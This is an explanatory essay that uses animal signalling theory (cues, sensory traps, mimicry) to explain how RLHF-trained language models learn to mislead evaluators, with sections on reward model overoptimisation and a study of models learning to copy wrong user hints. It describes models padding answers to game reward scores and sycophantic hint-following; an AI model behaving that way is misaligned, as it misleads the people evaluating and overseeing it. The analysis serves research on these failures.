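# How incidental marks of quality become ways to mislead evaluators

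## Cues, signals and how language models are trained on judgements

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text. In a second stage, they learn from judgements to write answers that people prefer. Someone picks the best of several answers to the same question, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like it. An evaluator here means any person or model that makes such judgements, whether to train models or to rank finished ones.

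Evaluators seldom have the time or knowledge to check everything in an answer, so they rely on features that good answers usually have. Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, and tidy formatting and a confident tone can also indicate quality. These features are informative as long as nothing produces them for their own sake. When training rewards them, the model may learn to produce them whether or not the answer is good. Biologists have studied a similar change in animals and have more exact terms for it.

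### Cue, signal and coercion

In their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper gave a widely used definition of a signal as "any act or structure which alters the behaviour of other organisms", provided that it "evolved because of that effect" and is "effective because the receiver's response has also evolved" (quoted in Reboul, 2015, *Why language really is not a communication system*).

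Wolves use a deer's limp to identify easy prey, but deer did not evolve limps to influence wolves. The limp is a cue rather than a signal, because it informs observers but its effect on them had no part in shaping it. A peacock's displayed tail is a signal. Peahens choose mates partly by the tail, so males with showier tails left more offspring, and the peahens' preference evolved too.

The clause about the receiver's response excludes acts such as pushing and shoving. Hasson (2000), in *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*, objected in writing to Maynard Smith that these would count as signals under an earlier version of the definition, which lacked the clause. A shove alters another animal's behaviour, and shoving may well have evolved because of that effect. But the shoved animal moves because of physics and not through any evolved response.

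The linguist Thom Scott-Phillips turned the definition into a test with two questions, one about the action and one about the reaction. If both are designed for their part in the exchange, as Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, puts it, the action is a signal; if only one is, it is a cue or coercion. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, sets the answers out in a table, which looks like this with the examples added:

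| | Did selection shape the action to affect the receiver? | Did selection shape the reaction to be affected by the action? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes | Yes | A peacock's tail and the peahen's choice |
| Cue | No | Yes | A deer's limp and the wolf's choice of prey |
| Coercion | Yes | No | A shove that moves a rival |

Coercion is a technical term here and covers more than force. Smit gives the example of female birds that favour red when they forage because red is associated with the seeds they eat. Males that evolve red plumage can exploit this preference. Their colour evolved to affect the females, whose response to red evolved for finding food. Biologists call this kind of coercion a sensory trap and have tested the idea in experiments on several species.

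Both cues and coercion can turn into signals. A dog has to bare its teeth before it bites, so bared teeth began as a cue to an attack and evolved into a threat display. Smit reports that signals have arisen more often from cues than from sensory traps, because a receiver benefits from attending to a cue from the start but may gain nothing from responding to a trap.

The two questions apply to any process that keeps some variants and drops others because of their effects, including processes that don't involve genes, such as the training of language models.

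### From comparisons to a trained policy

This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version for language models, in which people picked the best of four answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

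"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) describes training GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors. The result was a starting model for further training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt.

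Next came the reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues fitted it so that the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. A gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The fit uses people's choices but not their reasons, so any feature that helps to predict the choices can gain weight in the score, even if it is only correlated with quality. When the researchers tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in the fitting, the models picked the preferred answer only 69.6% of the time.

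In the last step the starting model becomes the policy, the standard term for the model in training. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Leaving aside an optional extra term, the quantity that the algorithm maximises is

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to that answer. The second term grows when the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely write. Its average over the policy's answers is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution differs from the starting model's. Researchers call the term the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep the policy from exploiting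 the reward model too much.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

The score used in training is a proxy reward, which stands in for true quality because nobody can measure that directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still sets up the problem this way. The gold reward encodes what people prefer but is not available during training, which instead uses a proxy fitted to a limited number of comparisons. In experiments, "gold reward" means a more trusted measure that researchers hold back from training and use to check the proxy.

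Goodhart's law describes the danger: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human labeller. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score at first rose along with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

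For one simple method the curve has a neat form. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one to keep. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy (this β has nothing to do with the one in the KL penalty). The gain peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, it is back to zero.

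In these experiments, the KL penalty did not make the policy better at a given distance from its starting point. It worked much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. How far a policy can safely move also depends on the data used to train the proxy. Aouad and colleagues derived that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, fitted this closely. To double the useful KL budget, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, which quickly becomes expensive.

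Random error in the proxy is not enough to make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues work through the simple case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise. Picking high-scoring answers then partly means picking lucky errors, so the gold reward is lower than the proxy suggests, but it still rises whenever the proxy does. One possible cause of a fall is a feature that accompanied quality in the comparisons but that training can produce without the quality.

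### An illustration: long answers

The following numbers are invented, to show how such a feature loses its information. Take 100 answers from a starting model. Half of them are long. Of the 50 long answers 80% are good, which makes 40, and of the 50 short ones 40% are good, which makes 20. So 60 of the 100 are good, and length is well worth looking at. By Bayes' rule, with two thirds of the good answers long (40 of 60),

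P(good | long) = P(long | good) × P(good) / P(long) = (2/3 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.8

Suppose people compare a random long answer with a random short one, always choose a good answer over a bad one, and toss a coin when the two are equally good. The long answer wins 70% of the time. A reward model whose only input is whether an answer is long or short would learn to score long answers higher by log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This difference doesn't come from an error by the labellers or in the fit, since the long answers in this set are better on average.

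Now training makes every answer long without changing its content. Answers that used to be short restate the question, add caveats nobody needs and close with a summary. The average proxy reward goes up by about 0.42, since half the answers have gained 0.85. Still, 60 answers in 100 are good. Every good answer is long and so is every bad one, and Bayes' rule gives

P(good | long) = (1 × 0.6) / 1 = 0.6

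The evaluator can no longer use length to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The chance that a long answer is good is now 60%, the base rate the evaluator could have given without looking at the answer. An evaluator who still trusts length as before will estimate 80%, which is 20 points too high. Padding leaves true quality unchanged in this example, but quality falls if the padding also wastes the reader's time or buries the useful part.

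The example assumes that the policy's answers get longer without getting better. A policy could also write longer answers by being more thorough, and then quality would rise with length. A reward for length is the same in both cases, so we have to measure which one happens in a real training run.

Maynard Smith had described the animal version of this argument, which Laidre and Johnstone retell in *Animal signals*. In a population where a threat display reliably precedes an attack, a mutant appears that gives the display without intending to attack. The mutant wins contests without fighting, so its kind spreads until every animal gives the display. The display then no longer predicts an attack, and receivers have no reason to heed it.

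### What padded length is

In the starting model, length is a cue. Answers are long because there is more to say, not because the evaluator pays attention to length, so the answer to the test's first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, because the evaluator has learned from experience to take length into account.

Training adds padding to a model's answers because padding raised the score, so the padding now exists for its effect on the evaluator. But the evaluator's preference for long answers formed earlier, on answers whose length came with substance, and padded answers had no part in forming it. Padding is therefore coercion, the term for a feature that exists for its effect on a receiver but did not shape the receiver's response.

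"Sensory trap" describes the mechanism better than a word that implies force, because the evaluator's response was useful in one setting and is now triggered in another. Mimicry is a related idea. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* defines a mimic's signals as ones that receivers have selected for their likeness to another organism's signals or cues, and the likeness need only be good enough to fool those receivers. A padded answer resembles a thorough one in roughly this way.

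Hasson preferred a broader definition, in which signals are traits that evolve because they change what the receiver knows, for better or worse, and deliberately included cheating. Padded length would count as a dishonest signal under that definition, but it isn't a signal under the stricter one because the evaluator has not yet adapted to it. The stricter definition is more useful for AI training because it requires asking separately whether the evaluator's response has changed since the policy began to exploit it.

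Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them, though most of their own comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. If people mark down padded answers in the new comparisons, the evaluator has begun to adapt. Font and Carazo (2010), in *Animals in translation*, write that this back-and-forth in animals can end with the signal either disappearing or settling into a form shaped by the contest between sender and receiver.

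None of this requires an intention to deceive, or even a representation of what the evaluator believes. The labellers choose the answers they like, the reward model fits their choices, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes the same point with a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any decision by the insect, and an image generator trained until a second network cannot distinguish its pictures from real ones. The paper calls both passive deception and distinguishes them from tactical deception, such as a poker bluff, where the player acts because of what the opponent will come to believe.

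Some definitions of AI deception don't require intention. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, borrow from the study of animal signals and ask whether a system's output leads the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system. Padding that earns a higher score seems to fit this definition. Their formal version is harder to apply because it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the system's, and a policy can learn to pad its answers without having any belief about whether they are good.

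## Animals that exploit a receiver's existing response

Padding raises a model's score because evaluators already respond to length. Many animal displays similarly depend on a response that receivers had before the display evolved. Biologists have tested this by cutting off the displayed feature, painting it on, or simulating thousands of generations of senders and receivers.

### Two routes to communication

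A signal needs a sender to produce it and a receiver to respond to it. Neither is much use without the other, so one has to exist first for some other reason.

Ritualization begins with an action that an animal performs for its own purposes. Others evolve to respond to it, and selection then exaggerates the action because of their response. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, give the example of urine as a territorial marker, which began with animals leaving their territory to urinate. A ritualized display can later lose its link to its original trigger and acquire new ones, such as courtship, a step that *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* calls emancipation.

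In sensory manipulation, the receiver's response exists before the signal that exploits it. Females of many insect species already gave priority to feeding on large prey, so a male that presented food gained an opportunity to mate. A trait that exploits an existing response in this way is called a sensory trap.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips compared the two routes in a simulation. Agents move around a grid with food at random places, and each carries a light. Four inherited numbers set how often an agent uses its light, how closely the light tracks the presence of food, how often the agent moves, and how strongly it heads for other agents' lights. The product of the first two measures the action (lighting up at food), and the product of the last two measures the reaction (moving towards lights). When both products are close to 1, the agents communicate. Agents that eat more have more offspring,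 and mutations occasionally replace one of the numbers.

The researchers ran each condition 500 times for 1,000 generations. When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged, although every agent would have gained from it. Turning on a light and following one are each useless unless other agents do the other.

Communication emerged when the agents started with either the action or the reaction already in place, but it emerged more reliably from the action. When they started with the reaction, communication was weaker if mutations could break the link between light and food than if the researchers held that link fixed. When they started with the action, letting mutations make agents ignore the lights made no significant difference. An existing reaction is a less reliable starting point because the cue that triggers it can become unreliable before communication is established.

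Moving around helps an agent find food even when nobody is signalling, while turning on a light has no benefit by itself. Agents that started with the light therefore had a separate reason to evolve movement. Blythe and Scott-Phillips tested this explanation by giving agents as much food for using their lights as they would have found by wandering. The difference between the two routes was then no longer significant.

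Agents in this simulation gained nothing by cheating, because only agents with the same inherited numbers could see their lights. The unreliability came from chance mutations. *How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) used an earlier mathematical model and also found that sensory manipulation needs more stringent conditions than ritualization. Its results suggest that the possibility of cheating favours ritualization further.

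Receivers may come to depend on an incidental feature even when a better source of information is available. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) simulated pairs of foragers in which only the sender could detect which of five sites held food. The sender could communicate with the receiver in a nest by varying the strength of a signal. After 25,000 generations in 40 populations, the receivers used the sender's arrival time or length of stay, both of which depended on how far away the food was, instead of signal strength.

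Arrival time began as a cue, and receivers used it almost at once. An average of 1.4 generations after arrival times first varied with the food's location, receivers were foraging better than is possible without communication. When the researchers made all senders move at the same speed, the pairs evolved a code based on signal strength. This code raised the share of scored time that receivers spent at the food from 47% to 51%, but took 42 times as many generations to appear. Length has a similar early advantage with evaluators, because it already carries information in their first comparisons.

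### Reliance first, mimicry second

Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, studied what happens when some senders can gain by misleading. Many poisonous animals have a distinctive look that predators avoid, and harmless species sometimes evolve the same look. Living predators already react to warning colours, so nobody can watch this signalling evolve from nothing in nature. The researchers therefore used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with mutations and compete for resources.

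Each organism began with a genome of 100 instructions, moved at random, and needed 10 units of resource to reproduce. A mutation could add an instruction to attack, which turned the organism into a predator. Further mutations could restrict its attacks to prey with a particular appearance.

The prey belonged to three classes, which predators could see:

- Half of the prey were poisonous at birth. Eating one reduced the predator's own store of resources.
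- A quarter were safe. A predator that ate one gained 25% of what the prey had gathered.
- A quarter were potential mimics. They were as nourishing as safe prey, but they could evolve an instruction that gave them the appearance of another class.

The team varied only the strength of the poison. At a poison level of 0.1, a predator with nine units lost a tenth of them by eating one poisonous animal. It then needed eight young prey with one unit each to reach the ten units required to reproduce. The researchers tested nine levels between 0.01 and 1, running each 30 times for about 4,200 generations. They counted poisonous prey as free from predation if at least 800 of a possible 1,000 were alive at the end.

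At levels below 0.2, predators never distinguished between the classes. Above 0.2 they nearly always evolved to avoid poisonous prey, and from 0.4 upwards they did so in every run. Mimics evolved to change their appearance at all levels. At 0.1 and 0.2 they had no clear preference for the poisonous look, but at 0.3 and 0.4 they clearly favoured it. Changing how much of a prey's resources a predator gained moved these thresholds, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

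Looking poisonous doesn't help a mimic while predators attack all prey alike. Once predators avoid prey that look poisonous, mimics that happen to look that way survive more often and leave more offspring. Lehmann and colleagues report that more mimics looked poisonous after predators had begun to respond to appearance. The ability to change appearance evolved even where predators ignored appearance, and predators' reliance on appearance then determined which look spread.

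### Testing the feature by itself

A female that mates with long-tailed males may be responding to the tail or to something that goes with it, such as vigour. Separating the two requires changing the tail without changing anything else about the male. Malte Andersson did this with wild widowbirds in Kenya in *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (1982). *Revisiting Andersson 1982* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2017) calls the study arguably the first experimental support for Darwin's theory of sexual selection.

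The male long-tailed widowbird is a six-inch bird with a tail about sixteen inches long, which it shows off in slow flights over its territory. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* describes how Andersson caught nine matched sets of four males and assigned the treatments at random. In each set, he cut one male's tail about six inches from the base and glued the removed feathers onto another male's tail, making it some ten inches longer. The other two males were controls. One had his feathers cut and glued back at their original length, in case the handling or the glue affected the result, and the other kept his tail as it was.

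The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests to their territories. Because of the random assignment, these males were no healthier on average than the others, so the females must have responded to the tail itself. The females also preferred lengthened tails to natural ones, so their preference extended beyond the length that males normally grow.

An experimenter can learn what a receiver responds to by breaking the link between a feature and quality. The experiment doesn't show whether long tails are informative in nature, and finding out whether the response usually benefits the receiver requires separate measurements.

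Females do not respond to every conspicuous feature. In *Sexual Selection of Multiple Handicaps in the Red-Collared Widowbird*, Pryke, Andersson and Lawes (2001) found that females of this related species chose males by tail length and ignored the red collar, or even chose against it. The collar matters in contests between males.

Female guppies generally prefer males with larger and brighter orange spots. This preference likely comes from an attraction to orange fruit, which guppies in Trinidad compete for when it falls into their streams. Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002), in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, put small painted discs into the streams and recorded which ones the fish pecked. Adult females pecked orange discs 117 times and red ones 68 times, but black, green and yellow discs only 13 times in total. Males also pecked mainly at orange and red, which a preference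 for orange mates would not explain.

Rodd and colleagues then tested laboratory-raised descendants of six wild populations. How strongly each population was attracted to orange discs explained 94% of the variation between populations in females' preference for orange males. Six populations is a small sample for such a precise figure, but the result is consistent with the idea that the preference began with food and males later exploited it.

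### Fish whose tails look like larvae

Splitfins (Goodeinae) are small freshwater fish from Mexico. Males of several species have a yellow band at the end of the tail. When the tail moves, the band looks like a wriggling damselfly larva, which many of these fish eat.

Researchers compared six fish species, some with no tail band and one with a bright yellow band set off by a black stripe. Females of all six spent more time near males with a conspicuous band. In species whose males have no band, the researchers painted one on with nail varnish, and females still preferred it, so the attraction appears to be older than the band. Fish from species without conspicuous bands also bit at banded tails. In one of these species, fish that could choose between a banded tail and a real larva attacked the tail first.

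In the species with the most elaborate bands, the fish showed much less of this feeding response, but females were still attracted to banded males. *Coevolución antagonista* (Saldívar Lemus, 2010), a thesis on the same six species, explains why the two responses might separate. A female that stopped reacting to anything yellow and wriggling would no longer mistake a tail for food, but she would also miss real larvae. Females that can distinguish a tail from a larva avoid the mistake and can still catch larvae.

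This explanation holds only if the trap harms females, and Saldívar Lemus tried to measure that harm. The experiment used 15 pregnant females of each species. Each female spent a week in a tank with five dragonfly larvae, next to a tank with two males from the species with the most conspicuous bands. The females watched and followed the males, spent little time searching for food and ate few larvae. In the most extreme cases they lost almost 10% of their weight, a serious loss for fish that feed their embryos throughout pregnancy.

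That experiment had no comparison group without bands, so captivity or unsuitable food could also have caused the weight loss. Saldívar Lemus therefore added a control in which the males had barely visible bands. A published follow-up, *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap* (Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus, 2012), reports that females exposed to the food-like ornament foraged less efficiently when hunting food that resembled it, and that the effect was larger in some species than in others.

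*Ameca splendens* didn't fit the expected pattern. It has the most elaborate band, so its females should have been the least distracted, yet they ate the fewest larvae. Saldívar Lemus points out that the species eats mainly plants and may have found little to eat in the tank. A change of diet could be another way to escape the trap, since a plant eater has less need to react to larvae.

### When a costly display becomes honest

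The yellow band harms males too. In *Ameca splendens*, males' tails had about three times as much damage as females', mostly in the band, and males lost weight as they regrew clipped fins. Saldívar Lemus concludes that the band began as an imitation of food but has become an honest signal of male quality.

The argument comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in the 1970s that a display can be reliable because it is costly. Suppose that a display brings a male a benefit B, and that it costs a strong male C(strong) and a weak male C(weak). Only strong males gain by displaying if

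C(strong) < B < C(weak)

Females can then trust the display. A large loss from displaying is not enough to make it trustworthy. If both kinds of male lose the same amount by displaying, and that amount is less than B, both will display and females will learn nothing from it.

Field studies often show that a trait burdens males, but not that it burdens weak males more. In Jackson's widowbird, for example, Staffan Andersson (1994), in *Costs of Sexual Advertising in the Lekking Jackson's Widowbird*, found that males late in growing their 20-centimetre tails were in poorer condition than males at an early stage. This suggests that growing the tail is a burden, but not that the burden is greater for weak males. The splitfin experiments measured the damage to males but not what females gain by choosing brighter bands. The evidence that the band now attracts females without giving them a false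 cue is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reveals a male's quality.

A language model can pad a bad answer as easily as a good one. Length therefore cannot become an honest signal in Zahavi's sense unless something makes bad answers harder to pad.

### Why receivers go on responding

The biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued in 1991 that receivers may do better to use a quick, less reliable indicator than to check what lies behind a feature that could mislead them, because checking can take time or energy or put them in danger. Female sticklebacks fit this argument. They are very selective between dull and bright males when comparing them is easy, but *Only distance matters* cites an experiment in which females became less selective after spending energy swimming against a current.

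Saldívar Lemus, drawing on work by the biologist John Christy, notes that a female who tries to ignore imitations will sometimes ignore the real thing. As imitations improve, she makes this mistake more often and gains less from trying to tell the two apart.

Receivers can also afford to be fooled if it happens rarely enough. Let p be the proportion of poisonous animals among prey that look poisonous. A predator gains G by eating a harmless one and loses L by eating a poisonous one. Ignoring the cost of searching, avoiding the look is better than attacking if pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as

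p > G / (G + L)

If a predator loses nine times as much by eating a poisonous animal as it gains by eating a harmless mimic, it does better to avoid all prey with the warning signal as long as more than one in ten of them is poisonous. A strong poison can therefore protect many mimics. When the loss is small, a few mimics are enough to make ignoring the warning the better choice.

In the Avida experiment, mimicry raised the poison level at which predators evolved to avoid the poisonous look, but did not prevent them from evolving to avoid it. The formula helps explain this. Without mimics, every animal that looks poisonous is poisonous, so p is 1 and even a small loss makes avoidance worthwhile. Lehmann and colleagues had two poisonous prey born for every potential mimic. If all the mimics looked poisonous and survived equally well, p would be two thirds, and avoidance would pay only if the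 loss were more than half the gain. The mix of appearances among mimics settled into a balance, as models of mimicry predict when each disguise protects less as it becomes more common.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested poor disguises, which predators saw through nine times out of ten. At poison levels of 0.3 and above, mimics adopted the poisonous look 29% to 41% as often as they did when the disguise was perfect. The researchers take this as evidence that crude mimicry can evolve. However, the figures were higher, 58% and 73%, at levels 0.1 and 0.2, where mimics had shown no clear preference for looking poisonous. Some of the poor mimics at levels of 0.3 and above may therefore have had the look by chance.

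The balance in Avida existed partly because the researchers fixed how many of each class were born. RLHF doesn't limit padded answers to a quarter of a policy's answers, so training can continue until every answer is padded.

### Arms races and their limits

Biologists disagree about how much honesty to expect. One tradition describes communication as a transfer of information, which makes honesty central. John Krebs and Richard Dawkins, as Reboul recounts, argued instead that communication is rooted in manipulation, with senders signaling because the response benefits them. Receivers in turn evolve to resist manipulation and to learn more about senders than it benefits senders to reveal. Krebs and Dawkins called the result an arms race and expected loud, repetitive displays where the two sides' interests conflict, and quieter signals that take less energy where both gain from being understood.

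In a more specific version, the chase-away model, males exploit a response in females. Mating because of this response harms the females, so they evolve to need a stronger stimulus or to ignore it. Males with more exaggerated ornaments then have the advantage, and the cycle repeats. Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus regard their foraging results as support for this model. The splitfins fit it only in part, because the females' feeding response to the band weakened, as the model predicts, but their sexual response did not.

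A common objection to the manipulation view, that receivers should stop responding if they never benefit, is sound if the response has only one use. The zoologist Devi Stuart-Fox raised it in a 2005 article on the splitfins, summarised on a University of Maryland course page, arguing that communication has to be honest on average or it would not get the response. But a sensory trap exploits a response that has another use, which can sustain it. A guppy that lost its attraction to orange would be harder to fool but would miss the fruit. In such cases the response has to benefit the animal on average across all its uses, so it can persist despite losses in one setting as long as the gains in another are large enough.

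Some traps may do receivers very little harm. Adult sea lampreys, which are jawless fish, swim up streams to spawn and follow the smell of larvae, a sign of good habitat for offspring. Mature males release large amounts of one of the attractants in that smell, which draws mature females to their nests. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication*, describe how these females avoid going to larvae by mistake. Larvae also release a second compound, in larger amounts than the attractant, that cancels the attraction for females ready to spawn.

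Fissette and colleagues tested whether females make the same distinction earlier, while they are still migrating. They released fish in a river that divides into two channels, with a mixture typical of males in one and a mixture typical of larvae in the other. The females showed no preference, but only 31 of the 140 fish in this comparison entered either channel, so the test could have missed a modest preference. When the researchers used the complete natural odours, migrating females preferred the larval odour, probably because it contains other attractive compounds.

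A migrating female that follows the scent of males instead of larvae still reaches a suitable stream, so the mistake does her little harm. A female ready to spawn has only a few days to find a mate, and following larvae would waste that time. The ability to tell the two scents apart by the second compound evolved for this later stage, when confusing them does more harm.

Splitfins and lampreys that respond badly leave fewer offspring, so the response changes over generations. No such selection acts on a reward model that overrates padded answers, so its bias toward longer answers remains until people retrain it.

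## Habits that spread with reward: arithmetic hints and ChatGPT's goblins

The policy, unlike the reward model, changes with every update and can pick up habits that nobody meant to teach it. Animal breeders have seen the same effect. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

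Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, retell Belyaev's experiment because they found a similar pattern in language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common by changing the probability of answers that carry it. To track such traits, they derived an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection.

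### The Price equation

Suppose every possible answer has a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it contains a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over everything the policy might write, with each answer counted in proportion to its probability. A training update multiplies the probability of each answer by some weight w. A weight of 1.4 makes an answer 40% more probable, and a weight of 0.6 makes it 40% less probable. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average weight, E[w], is 1.

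The new trait level is the average of w times s under the old probabilities. The change is therefore

ΔT = E[ws] − E[s] = E[ws] − E[w]E[s] = Cov(w, s)

The second step uses E[w] = 1, and the last uses the definition of covariance. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take four equally likely answers, two of which contain a list:

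| Answer | Contains a list (s) | Old probability | Weight (w) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The share of answers with a list rises by 0.15, from 0.50 to 0.65. The covariance of w and s is also 0.15, because the average of w times s is (1.4 + 1.2)/4 = 0.65 and the product of their averages is 1 × 0.50 = 0.50.

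If the reward here depends only on whether the facts are right, lists spread because the two answers with lists happened to be more accurate. If A and D had contained the lists instead, their weights would have averaged 1 and the share of lists would have stayed at 0.50, even though the update would have changed the probabilities just as much.

Researchers can also track traits inside the model, such as how active some part of the network is while it processes an answer. The score of the very same answer can then change by an amount Δs as the network changes, which adds a second term:

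ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs]

The first term is selection and the second is transmission. The transmission term is zero for a trait of the text itself, because an answer with a list has a list no matter which version of the model writes it.

### Wrong hints that models learned to follow

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality. The reward was the same in every condition and had no flaw, so a correct reward is enough to spread a useless trait.

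They then trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards. It answered arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing one of four options. Each prompt also included a hint from a user suggesting one of the options. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, regardless of the hint.

The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a sixth condition had no hints. All six conditions used the same arithmetic questions. The researchers did three runs per condition. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

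To test whether a model followed hints, the researchers gave it 512 further questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it than when the hint named another. A model that always copies the hint scores 1, and one that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses at random or always picks B.

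Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, were still almost unaffected by hints at the end of training.

With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so a hint with 25% accuracy doesn't help. Copying a hint that is right half the time doubles a guesser's score. The tendency to copy should therefore start to spread at some accuracy above 25%, but the experiment couldn't show where because it tested no accuracies between 25% and 50%.

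Unlike the trait in the simulation, copying helped to cause the reward as well as accompanying it, because it was an easy way to get correct answers. Copying a wrong hint was never rewarded, but a model that can't do the sum can't distinguish wrong hints from right ones. Answers were also limited to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left the model little room to work anything out. A model that can reliably do the arithmetic would gain less from copying, so the result may be weaker in larger models on questions this easy.

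Soubki and colleagues call the habit sycophancy. Their cumulative estimates from the Price equation ended within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. This agreement shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance, which matters because nobody can list everything a language model might write. It doesn't test a theory of how models learn, because the equation is true by definition for a trait of the text.

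### Features inside the model

A second experiment tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base during training on grade-school maths problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can interpret. Before training, they chose five features whose activity correlated with correct answers, five whose activity correlated with wrong answers and five unrelated to either.

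Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, while the unrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change came in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy on its training problems kept improving long after that, from about 16% at the start to 63% at the end. Across individual updates, the changes given by the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes and a slope of 1.02, where a slope of 1 would mean that the sizes matched perfectly.

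For this test, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the score of a given answer could not change and transmission was zero. When they trained every layer, the average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for features associated with correct answers, but only 2% for features associated with wrong ones.

For one feature, the two terms had opposite signs. Early in training, selection raised its level by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature became less active overall. Someone watching only the average would have concluded that training was working against answers with this feature, when it was making them more common. The first estimates of the two terms were unreliable because a few answers had most of the weight, but fresh samples confirmed the signs in all three runs.

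### From accounting to forecasting

Calculating w requires the model's probabilities from both before and after the update. The Price equation can therefore break down a change that has already happened, but predicting the next update's effect requires a further assumption about how rewards turn into weights.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes such an assumption. Beam is the company's first open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. During reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

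Suppose that a share p of the answers show some behaviour, and that their rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the other answers. Advantages average zero within a group, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − p) and the others have −gp. Each kind gets a push equal to its average advantage times its share of the answers. That comes to +gp(1 − p) for the behaviour and −gp(1 − p) for its absence. The difference between the two moves the log odds of the behaviour, L:

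dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

The constant κη captures how quickly a model learns under a particular training recipe. Reflection calls g the selective advantage, a term from population genetics. Behaviours spread when g is positive, become rarer when it is negative, and stay about as common as they were at the start when it is near zero.

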